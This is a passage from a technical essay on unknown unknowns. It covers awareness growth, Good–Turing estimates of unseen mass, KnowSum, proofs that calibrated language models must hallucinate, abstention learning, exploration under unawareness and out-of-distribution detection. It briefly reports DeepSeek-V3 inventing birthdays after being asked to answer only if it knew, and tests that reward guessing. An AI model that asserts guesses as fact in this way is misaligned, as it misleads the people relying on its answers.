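One could reply that you already knew about the owner, so you are only correcting a careless mistake. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you could not have drawn the conclusion earlier, because you had not considered that dialogue could be easy or difficult.

Another reply divides the change into two steps. You first become aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then you learn something that changes them. Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops such a rule by adding a conditioning step to reverse Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing triggers the second step. This seems right about the cinema, where nobody has told you anything new about tonight's film. In other cases, the discovery itself may be evidence. Halpern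 and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, point out that an agent who discovers something also learns that they had been unaware of it. If you had been wondering whether your guide to the cinema's programme was complete, finding a film that it omits would show you that it wasn't.

Philosophers disagree about whether a better version of the rule is possible. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of it gives the right results, and that we also need to consider people's dispositions towards propositions they are unaware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before a rule for extending credences to the new set. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison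 between the old ones. That seems correct, but someone who has just thought of a new possibility still has to judge whether it is relevant.

### Doubts about the starting credences

Schipper asks why people should keep their old ratios, given that they formed them using an incomplete list. In his model, an agent considers several *priors*, or sets of starting credences, has a second-order credence in each, and uses the prior with the highest second-order credence. When the agent becomes aware of new possibilities, it extends every prior by reverse Bayesianism, divides each prior's second-order credence among its extensions, and uses the extension with the highest second-order credence.

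Suppose you have second-order credence 0.9 in a prior that makes a thriller and a comedy equally likely, and 0.1 in one that makes a thriller twice as likely as a comedy. You use the prior with the higher credence, which is the first. You then realise that the dialogue could be easy or difficult. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how to split each genre's probability between the two, so you might consider ten extensions of the first prior, with credence 0.09 each, but only one extension of the second, with credence 0.1. The extension of the second prior now has the highest credence, so you switch to thinking a thriller is twice as likely as a comedy.

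An observer would think you had broken reverse Bayesianism, although you applied it at both levels. This can happen however small your initial doubt is, as long as you consider enough extensions of the first prior. Schipper thinks his rule may suit ideas that transform how someone sees a situation, and that the ordinary rule suits less dramatic discoveries.

The switch depends on using only the most probable prior. If you averaged the priors instead, your credence in a thriller would be about 0.52 before and after the discovery. The switch also does not depend on what you discovered, since you would make it even if the difficulty of the dialogue were irrelevant to the genre. So Schipper's rule allows people to change their ratios, but it does not explain why the party or the cinema owner gives them a reason to change them.

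### Checking a credence in the unknown

Karni and Vierø's bets can reveal that a patient has credence 0.05 in an unlisted effect, but not whether that credence is a good one. If an unlisted effect appears, 0.05 may still have been right, because events with that probability sometimes happen. If none appears, that does not prove 0.05 was too high, and some effects take decades to appear. This problem does not arise for the utility of the unknown, which describes an attitude and does not predict anything.

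An outside observer can judge such a credence better with many similar cases. Suppose a doctor gives credence 0.10 to "something not on my list" for each of 1,000 patients. If later tests find an unlisted disease in about 100 of them, her credence matched the frequency. If the number is 300, she trusted her lists too much. But this check works only if someone eventually makes the correct diagnosis. If a patient has a virus that nobody has described and the hospital records influenza, which is on her list, the case wrongly counts as a listed disease.

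Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that people can learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to have missed something, even though they cannot predict what it will be. The evidence for a credence that a list is incomplete therefore has to come mainly from how often similar lists have turned out to be incomplete. This evidence is easiest to collect when someone samples repeatedly from the same source, such as an urn with balls of unknown colours, and can estimate the chance of a new colour from frequencies. Schipper's *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies reverse Bayesianism to such sampling, so that drawing a new colour leaves the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. For a one-off question, such as whether the true theory of gravity is one that nobody has thought of, there are no similar cases to count,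 except perhaps the history of earlier theories.

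## Can the amount still unseen be estimated from what has been seen?

Suppose you draw 1,000 balls from an urn without knowing which colours it contains, noting each ball's colour and putting it back. The probability that the next ball will be a colour you have not seen is called the *missing mass*. You can estimate it by dividing the number of colours you saw exactly once by the number of draws. If you saw 200 colours exactly once, the estimate is 200/1,000, or 0.20.

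Alan Turing devised this method and I. J. Good published it in 1953, so statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate. Anyone with a record of past observations can use it to set a credence in the catch-all "something not on my list", which covers the unknown unknowns, meaning the possibilities the observer is unaware of.

### Why colours seen once matter

Any of your 1,000 draws could have come last. If it had, its colour would have been new to you only if none of the other 999 balls shared it, which means that you saw that colour exactly once. This is true of 200 of your draws, so a fifth of them would have shown you a new colour if made last, and the next draw should have about the same chance of doing so. This estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n for n draws, because it compares each ball with 999 others, while the next ball has 1,000 predecessors.

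The colours you saw twice or more also carry some information. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) shows that the average missing mass depends almost entirely on the average numbers of colours seen once, twice, three times and so on. The Good–Turing estimate is the first term of their formula. The second term subtracts the number of colours seen twice divided by the number of possible pairs of draws. With 160 such colours in 1,000 draws, it subtracts 160/499,500, or about 0.0003.

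The larger problem is that the estimate varies from sample to sample. Lee and Böhme used an algorithm to search for formulas with a smaller typical error. The formulas it found had about 80% of the mean squared error of Good–Turing, so there seems to be only modest room for improvement.

David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved limits on this variation in 2003. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use such results to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

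|estimate − missing mass| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is about 0.16 for 1,000 draws and 0.016 for 100,000. An estimate of 0.20 from 1,000 draws therefore guarantees only that the missing mass is between about 0.04 and 0.36. The margin is this wide because it has to hold for every possible urn. If the urn contains about 620 equally common colours, for example, the error after 1,000 draws is usually below 0.05.

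You cannot tell from the estimate what the unseen colours are or how many there are. A missing mass of 0.20 could consist of 124 colours as common as the ones you have seen, or of a million colours that each turn up, on average, once in five million draws. A clinic with a missing mass of 0.20 should expect one patient in five to have a disease it has not recorded before, but it cannot use the estimate to work out which diseases to test for.

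### How the count can mislead

The method assumes that the draws are independent, the source stays the same and the observer can tell the kinds apart. Suppose the clinic has recorded the diagnoses of 1,000 patients and one of these assumptions fails.

If the patients come in pairs from the same households and share their infections, every disease appears at least twice, so the estimate is 0 no matter how many diseases remain unseen. Removing duplicates causes the opposite error. If a clerk keeps only one record for each disease, every disease appears exactly once and the estimate is 1.

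A change in the source is harder to notice because nothing in the records looks wrong. The clinic can use winter diagnoses to estimate how often new diseases will appear among winter patients, but even more winter records would not help it account for a virus that arrives in June.

Finally, the estimate may be too low if doctors record new diseases as familiar ones, and it can be too high if they misspell diagnoses. If they misspell the diagnoses of 50 patients with common diseases, each in a different way, the records gain 50 spurious diseases and the estimate rises by 0.05.

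### Knowledge a model has not yet expressed

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, apply the same idea to language models with a method called KnowSum. The model takes the place of the urn, and the person testing it is unaware of some of what it could produce. A model asked to name theorems keeps returning to famous ones such as Pythagoras's, so rarer ones that it could also name may not appear even after hundreds of requests. KnowSum has five steps:

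1. *Generation.* Ask the model the same question many times. For theorems, Li and colleagues asked for 20 names, 30,000 times.
2. *Verification.* Discard invalid answers. A theorem had to appear on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki.
3. *Clustering.* Merge different names for the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras".
4. *Counting.* Find how many items appeared once, how many appeared twice, and so on.
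5. *Extrapolation.* Estimate how many new items would appear in t times as many further answers. Li and colleagues set t to 100.

The last step estimates a number of items, which is harder than estimating the chance that the next item is new. If n₁ items appeared once, n₂ twice and n₃ three times, a formula from 1956 by Good and George Toulmin predicts t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − … new items. When t is 100, the first three weights are 100, −10,000 and 1,000,000, so tiny accidents in the counts swamp the answer. KnowSum therefore uses a *smoothed* version, which stops after k terms and shrinks each weight:

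new items ≈ Σ −(−t)ˢ · P(at least s successes in k trials) · nₛ, for s = 1 to k

Each trial succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1). With t = 100 and k = 8, the first three weights are about 7.7, −26 and 52. These are far smaller in magnitude, but a few extra items in one count can still change the total noticeably.

The nine models that Li and colleagues tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results do not cover current systems. The table shows six of the nine models.

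| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems estimated in total | Diseases seen | Diseases estimated in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older ChatGPT-3.5, but its estimated total of known theorems is higher because more of those it named appeared only rarely in its answers. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary tests can rank models wrongly. Seven of the nine models had expressed more than half of their estimated knowledge of theorems, which does not fit the paper's statement that models typically express only 20–50% of what they are estimated to know.

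Li and colleagues checked the method by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part. The totals in the table are extrapolations to a hundred times as many answers, and nobody has checked them at that scale.

Some of these totals are inconsistent with each other. For Mistral 7B, the method estimates 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of every kind. For DeepSeek-V3, it estimates 241 results with "theorem" in their names but only 203 when lemmas, laws, formulas and similar results are included.

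The totals also depend on the prompt and the model's settings. Clearer instructions, requests for 20 names instead of 10, and settings that make the output more random all increased both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. KnowSum therefore estimates what a model would eventually produce with one prompt and one set of settings. DeepSeek-V3 named 148 theorems, while a much smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters named 1,035. DeepSeek-V3 probably named fewer because it gave much the same list each time, not because it knew so much less mathematics.

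The estimate depends just as much on the verifier. The figure of 1,189 for ChatGPT-4o counts only results whose names include the word "theorem". When Li and colleagues also accepted eleven other terms, such as "lemma" and "conjecture", the estimate rose to 2,410. In both cases the verifier checks only that a name exists, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding the theorem.

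### Facts that appear once in training

In KnowSum, a tester samples a model's answers. A language model's training data are also a sample, drawn from everything people write. Kalai and Vempala's main result makes precise how the facts missing from that sample affect how often the model makes false statements. These false statements are close to unknown unknowns in the sense of confident error, because the model's text asserts them without qualification, but the model can give any particular one a tiny probability.

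The result is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example is a sentence about who had a tuna sandwich for lunch, where and why. Suppose that 20% of such facts in the training data appear exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the facts the source will produce in future are missing from the data. A model that only repeated its training data would give the facts in it a total probability of 1, although they make up only about 80% of what the source produces. To match the source, the model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the data. Nearly all of those statements are false, and the training data can't be used to identify the true ones.

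The argument requires the model to be calibrated, which here means that the statements it produces with a given probability appear in the source with that same frequency on average. In the usual sense, calibration means that confidence matches success rate. A perfect copy of the source is calibrated in the sense used here and never produces a falsehood. A model that picks uniformly from all possible statements is also calibrated in this sense, but almost everything it produces is false.

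Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99%,

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. If the share is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million documents and falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one, the rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19%.

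This simplest version of the bound has demanding conditions:

- The documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, and each contains at most one fact.
- Everything in the training data is true.
- The model generates text without a prompt.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency.

Real training data violate all of these conditions. Kalai and Vempala argue that errors in the data or misleading prompts would only increase the rate of falsehoods, but they accept that other departures from their model might reduce it. The last condition also excludes anything that follows a rule, such as arithmetic. And most books and articles appear many times on the web, so the theorem does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

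No higher floor is possible in general, because a simple model comes close to this one. The model memorises its training data, then picks an unseen statement at random with probability 0.20 and a memorised fact at random otherwise. At most 20% of its statements are false. It is also nearly calibrated despite being useless, so calibration of this kind requires little.

### Questions and "I don't know"

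The 2024 bound does not work well for birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term of the formula is 300/364, or 0.82, and the floor falls below zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that covers this case and allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know".

They need calibration at only one threshold, a probability of 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Call a statement *favoured* if the model gives it a probability above this threshold. The model must produce favoured statements about as often as the training source does. Suppose again that 20% of the source's birthday statements are missing from the training data, and that the favoured statements are exactly the ones in the training data.

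1. Favoured statements make up 80% of what the source produces, so by calibration they make up 80% of what the model produces.
2. The other 20% of the model's output consists of statements that each have a probability of at most 1/E.
3. There is one true statement for every 364 false ones, so the true statements among these have a total probability of at most 1/364, or about 0.003.
4. At least 19.7% of the model's output is therefore false.

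A model might instead favour some unseen dates over others, but most of those it favoured would be wrong. The general proof covers both strategies by using the model to sort statements into true and false. On a test set that is half true and half false, the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting errors. In the example, the model labels 20% of the true statements as false, which is 10% of the test set, so its rate of false output is again at least about 20%.

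For arbitrary questions, the full lower bound on the error rate is again the share of training examples whose question appears only once with a real answer, minus 2/364 for birthdays, any miscalibration, and a term that shrinks as the data grow. With 100 million examples and a share of 20%, a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models should be calibrated in this sense after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If a model produced favoured statements too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training should remove most of the mismatch.

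The floor applies only to the *base model* produced by pretraining. Later training can teach a model to say "I don't know" much more often than the text it was pretrained on does. The model is then no longer calibrated, so the floor no longer applies. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never make a false statement. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* can therefore mislead, and Kalai and Vempala warn that it does not mean false statements are inevitable. Later training does not always succeed, however. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues blame such failures largely on tests that reward guessing.

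### Giving up calibration

Even if calibration forces a base model to make false statements, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not by itself prevent them. In their terms, a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and its innovation rate is the total probability of those statements. They assume that everything in the training data is true, so a model that never innovates never makes a false statement. They prove that a model that innovates almost certainly makes some, whether or not it is calibrated.

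Their main bound needs only two of the earlier assumptions about facts: true statements are rare, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If K is the largest possible number of facts and U the number of unseen statements, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

If there are a million unseen statements for every fact, then with probability at least 99%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This is less surprising given that a "fact" here means any statement that the source sometimes produces, so a true statement that the source never produces counts as false. The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true also rules out a model that can work out new truths, for instance by proving a theorem.

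Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as the training data grow and eventually rules nothing out. Training on more text does not weaken Das and Srivastava's bound for a model with a given innovation rate. More text might still lead a model to innovate less, since fewer facts would be missing.

Das and Srivastava also restate their bound in terms of missing mass, but this version is much weaker because it divides the missing mass by K + 1. With a million facts and a missing mass of 0.20, the lower bound is less than one false statement in a million. It shows that some false statements must occur, but it does not give a useful estimate of how many.

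In a small experiment, the researchers trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews and compared how often the output was new with how often it failed to look like a review, as judged by a person and by four language models. The two rates rose and fell together for every judge. However, looking like a review is very different from being true, and these models choose each word based on at most the previous six. It is not known whether the pattern holds for modern language models. Developers could check, since it is easy to measure how often a model's output is new with access to its training data, but they rarely release that data for commercial models.

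### When the source changes as it learns

Some AI systems deliberately generate new candidates, such as proofs or molecules, keep those that pass a check, and train on them. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically and shows why the Good–Turing estimate is a poor guide to how much such a system has left to discover.

Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate proofs and 200 of them appear exactly once. Dividing 200 by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.20 for the chance that the next candidate will differ from everything in this batch. That candidate could still be invalid, or it could be a proof that the system found last month, so the chance of a valid discovery might be only 0.001. One can estimate that chance directly by checking the candidates and calculating the share that are both valid and absent from the archive. But if only one in a million is a discovery,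 a batch of 1,000 will almost always contain none.

Retraining also changes the source. If training repeatedly rewards candidates for resembling those the system has already accepted, it can keep lowering the relative probability of other valid candidates. If that probability halves in every round, it is about a million times smaller after 20 rounds, and the system may never generate those candidates. Its output becomes repetitive, few candidates appear only once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls towards 0 even though valid candidates remain unseen. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that pulling each new version of the model back towards a fixed starting distribution prevents this, provided that the starting distribution gives the missing candidates some probability.

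Even a system that keeps exploring needs more and more attempts to find each new valid candidate. If the jth most common valid candidate has a probability proportional to 1/j², finding ten times as many distinct candidates takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

A fixed rate of checking errors also does more damage as discoveries become rarer. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the checker accepts every valid candidate but also 1% of invalid ones. If 10% of candidates are new and valid, about 5% of the additions to the archive are false. If only 0.1% are new and valid, the false share rises to 83%, and the system then trains on those falsehoods. Formal proofs avoid this problem because software can check every step. For many scientific hypotheses, a check may take years of experiments.

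## What can a learning agent guarantee when its model of the world is incomplete?

An agent that knows roughly how much it has not seen must still decide what to do about it. It could decline to answer some questions, search for what is missing, or watch for inputs unlike any it has seen before. Researchers have proved guarantees for all three strategies, but only under assumptions about what lies outside the agent's model. In this section, unknown unknowns are possibilities the agent is unaware of, and they often lead to confident errors.

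### Answering only when certain

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a form of learning known as KWIK, after the paper's title. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. An opponent chooses the questions, and the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it observes the outcome. The guarantee has two parts:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer the learner gives is within ε of the truth.
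- The learner says "I don't know" at most B times, whatever the opponent asks. B can depend on ε, δ and the set of hypotheses, but not on the number of questions.

For example, a learner can estimate a biased coin's chance of landing heads to within 0.1, with 95% probability, by saying "I don't know" for the first 185 tosses and then giving the share of heads so far.

A method called enumeration works if the set of hypotheses is finite and observations contain no noise. The learner answers if all remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", observes the outcome and discards every hypothesis that predicted something else. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so a learner with m hypotheses outputs "I don't know" at most m − 1 times.

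Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One patron, the instigator, always causes a fight unless another patron, the peacemaker, is also there. With three patrons, there are six hypotheses about who plays which role. Suppose Ann is the instigator and Bob is the peacemaker.

| Who is in the bar | What the remaining hypotheses predict | Owner's answer | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
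|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob and Cal | All six: no fight | No fight | No fight | 6 |
| Ann | Two: fight; four: no fight | I don't know | Fight | 2 |
| Bob and Cal | Both: no fight | No fight | No fight | 2 |
| Ann and Bob | One: fight; one: no fight | I don't know | No fight | 1 |

The owner has said "I don't know" twice and now knows who is who. With ten patrons there would be 90 hypotheses, so the owner would say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who simply memorised what happened with each group might need to see all 1,024 groups.

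Now suppose there is no peacemaker, and Ann causes a fight whenever she comes. All six hypotheses are then false. A fight breaks out when Ann comes alone and when she comes with Bob, so the owner concludes that Cal is the peacemaker. When Ann and Cal come together, the owner confidently predicts no fight and is wrong. Only one hypothesis is left, so the owner never says "I don't know" again. In the KWIK protocol, learners observe outcomes only after saying "I don't know", so the owner keeps making the same mistake.

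Li, Littman and Walsh point out that if a learner runs out of hypotheses, the truth must lie outside the set. The bar owner can never run out, because the owner gets new information only when the hypotheses disagree, and with only two possible outcomes, at least one hypothesis must then be right. The number of "I don't know"s also stays within its limit, so nothing looks wrong. An owner who watched the bar after every prediction would discover the problem the first time Ann and Cal came in together.

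Even when the truth is in the set, a learner that refuses to guess can say "I don't know" far more often than a guessing learner would be wrong. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only if certain switches out of 40 are on. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

### Abstaining when no hypothesis is true

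Li, Littman and Walsh left open what an agent should do when the truth lies outside the set of hypotheses it considers. Work from 2026 gives a partial answer for a setting where an opponent no longer chooses every question.

Suppose a learner must say which doses of a drug are safe, knowing only that there is some cutoff. An opponent can keep asking about doses between the highest one known to be safe and the lowest one known to be unsafe, so a learner that never guesses may have to say "I don't know" forever. If the doses are instead chosen at random, then after 999 of them the chance that the next one falls in this gap is at most 2 in 1,000, because it would have to be the closest of the 1,000 to the cutoff on its side, and at most two doses can be.

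In 2023, Goel and colleagues proposed a model between these extremes. Some questions come at random from a fixed source, an adversary inserts others, and the learner is never told which are which. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an "I don't know" counts against it only if the question came from the source.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show how much a learner's guarantees depend on knowing the source of the questions. Their results use the VC dimension, the largest number of questions for which the hypotheses allow every combination of yes and no answers. When this number is 1, as it is for the drug doses, a learner that knows the probability of each question can get through 10,000 questions with at most 32 mistakes and, on average, at most two needless "I don't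 know"s.

A learner that does not know these probabilities faces a harsher trade-off. If the adversary fixes its questions in advance, the learner can keep its mistakes to about T^α and its needless "I don't know"s to about T^(1−α) over T questions, for any α from 0 to 1. Setting α to 1/2 gives roughly 100 of each in 10,000 questions, ignoring constant factors. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) had already shown that some such trade-off is unavoidable. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) explains why, using hypotheses that correspond to paths through a branching tree. The adversary can arrange the questions so that the learner learns nothing from its mistakes that would help it with later questions.

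These results all assume that one hypothesis is right about every question. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops this assumption and compares the learner with the best hypothesis in the set. The method combines many rules, such as "doses below 40 mg are safe, doses above 45 mg are not, and I don't know about the rest". The learner picks a rule at random for each question, and becomes less likely to pick rules that have given wrong answers. For suitable sets of hypotheses, the mistakes beyond those of the best hypothesis and the needless "I don't know" answers both grow roughly as T^(2/3) over T questions, or on the order of 10,000 for a million questions.

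In the bar without a peacemaker, the best of the six hypotheses is wrong on a quarter of evenings if every group of patrons is equally common. Montasser's guarantee would allow the owner to be wrong at about the same rate. The guarantee still holds when the truth is not among the six hypotheses, but it no longer ensures that the answers are right.

### Searching for unknown actions

An agent can also be unaware of things it could do. A humanoid robot, for example, can combine its basic movements in so many ways that its designers cannot list all the useful sequences. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) studies this problem using Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. The agent starts out aware of only some of its actions, but it has a special action, *explore*, which may reveal a new one.

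Let D(j, t) be the probability that the tth attempt to explore succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and all earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues show that the agent can learn to act near-optimally, meaning almost as well as an agent that knew every action from the start, if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is infinite. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this, even if the agent knows the number of actions and the highest reward.

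To see why, suppose one action is left to find. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, t))

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the first t chances. If S grows without limit, the chance of failure approaches 0. If S has a finite limit, the product levels off above 0. The table compares chances that fall roughly as 1/t with chances that fall roughly as 1/t².

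| Attempts | Chance of not finding the action if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1) | Chance of not finding the action if D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |

In the right-hand column, the agent has a one-in-two chance of never finding the action, however long it searches.

Even an infinite sum can grow too slowly to be useful in practice. To reduce the chance of failure to 1%, S has to reach about 4.6. This takes about 100 attempts if S grows as ln t, but about 10⁴³ attempts if S grows as ln(ln t + 1).

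Halpern and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns to act near-optimally whenever the sum is infinite. It uses D to calculate how many times to explore in each state, and does not require the number of actions as an input. With a single state, an accepted failure rate of 5% and chances of 1/(t + 1), it stops exploring after about 120 attempts.

The agent does have to know D and realise that it might be missing something, since otherwise it has no reason to explore. D is hard to establish from experience, because whether the sum is infinite does not depend on any finite number of its terms, so no record of past attempts can settle it. The agent needs to know how the search works. If it tests a finite list of helicopter controls at random, every attempt has the same chance of success, so the sum is infinite. This reasoning does not apply to a mathematician looking for a new method of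 proof, who has no such list to test.

The algorithm also assumes that having more undiscovered actions never makes it harder to find one. If D(j, t) were 1/(t + j), an agent with 900 undiscovered actions would have a 90% chance of finding none of them in 100 attempts, and could easily conclude that none were left. Knowing an upper limit on the number of actions would solve this problem, because the agent could work out how long to keep trying. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) extends the model to robots whose movements vary continuously, and analyses searches with more guidance.

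Unknown states are easier to handle than unknown actions, because an agent that arrives in a new state can try the actions it already has. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm that initially gives each newly discovered state the average value of the states the agent already knows. They prove that the total reward lost, compared with the best policy, grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. After 100 times as many episodes, the average loss per episode is therefore about a tenth as large.

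The proof depends on what Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition: with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. This may be a reasonable assumption for a spacecraft leaving a habitable planet, but not for a prospector looking for gold. If the condition fails, the agent may undervalue an excellent state and stop returning to it. The algorithm gives the highest possible value to states known at the start, which encourages the agent to try them. Doing the same for new states would seem to make the condition unnecessary, but the agent would have to explore more.

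### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A program can also encounter something new without looking for it. In *open-set recognition*, it has to classify inputs from familiar classes and flag inputs from any other class. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) uses Rumsfeld's terms to describe the classes. For a program that tells cats from dogs, cats and dogs are known knowns, and background images labelled as neither are known unknowns. Zebras are an unknown known if the program has a description of them but no pictures, and an unknown unknown if it has no information about them.

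Other writers use the terms differently. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a new picture of a cat at test time is an unknown known. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls every class missing from training an unknown unknown, whereas *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the basic open-set task as one of known unknowns, because the model allows for further classes. Both descriptions make some sense, since the program has no class for zebras but its "none of these" option covers them.

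Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a program trained only on familiar examples can learn to flag unfamiliar inputs. They call detection *learnable* if an algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every familiar and unfamiliar source under consideration.

Detection is not learnable if those sources can be anything, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Suppose a program has seen only influenza patients, and a new virus causes exactly the same symptoms. If 1% of future patients have the virus, the best rule is to treat the symptoms as familiar, which is wrong 1% of the time. If 90% have it, the best rule is to flag them, which is wrong 10% of the time. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can come close to the best rule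 in both. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that only have to rank inputs by how unfamiliar they seem.

Detection can be impossible even when normal and abnormal data never overlap. Suppose a sensor's normal readings can fall anywhere between 0 and 100 except in one very narrow gap, and a faulty sensor's readings always fall in that gap. A thousand normal readings leave about a thousand spaces between them, with no way to tell which one contains the gap. A detector that flags every space will reject almost every normal reading, and one that accepts every space will miss the fault.

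Fang and colleagues proved that this problem arises for many sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, but conjectured that detection would be learnable if one of the rules made no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved the conjecture in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* and showed that allowing every possible rule does not help either. If a tenth of future inputs are unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 9% in every case without overlap, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

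Stronger assumptions make detection possible. Suppose faulty readings are always more than 5 units away from every normal one. A detector can then accept any reading within 5 units of a training example, and it will never accept a fault. With 1,000 training examples, it will wrongly flag fewer than 1% of normal readings on average, however they are distributed between 0 and 100. If normal readings could be arbitrarily large, the detector would still improve with more data, but nobody could say in advance how much data it needed. Garov and Chaudhuri prove results for several such assumptions:

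| What the designer can assume | Is detection learnable? | Can the designer know in advance how much data is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar region |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs can change | Yes | Only with a known limit on the size of the familiar region |
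| No overlap, and a familiar region that contains every point between any two of its points | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, with familiar inputs spread through the region instead of concentrated on its edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some cases. When only finitely many familiar sources are possible, it is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single rule does almost as well as possible both on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar source that might accompany them. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the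 result gives little practical reassurance.

Many practical detectors use a network trained to tell familiar classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this training does not require such networks to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect dogs. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random dog picture as less familiar than a random training-class picture, was 0.537, barely above chance (0.5). The network's features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily, even though the pictures themselves are easy to tell apart.

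Using the network's confidence does not solve this. Low confidence shows that the network cannot decide between familiar labels, which may mean only that a picture of a cat is blurred. A cat–dog classifier can also label an airplane confidently if the airplane has the features the classifier uses to separate cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove the underlying mismatch.

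### Assumptions about what lies outside

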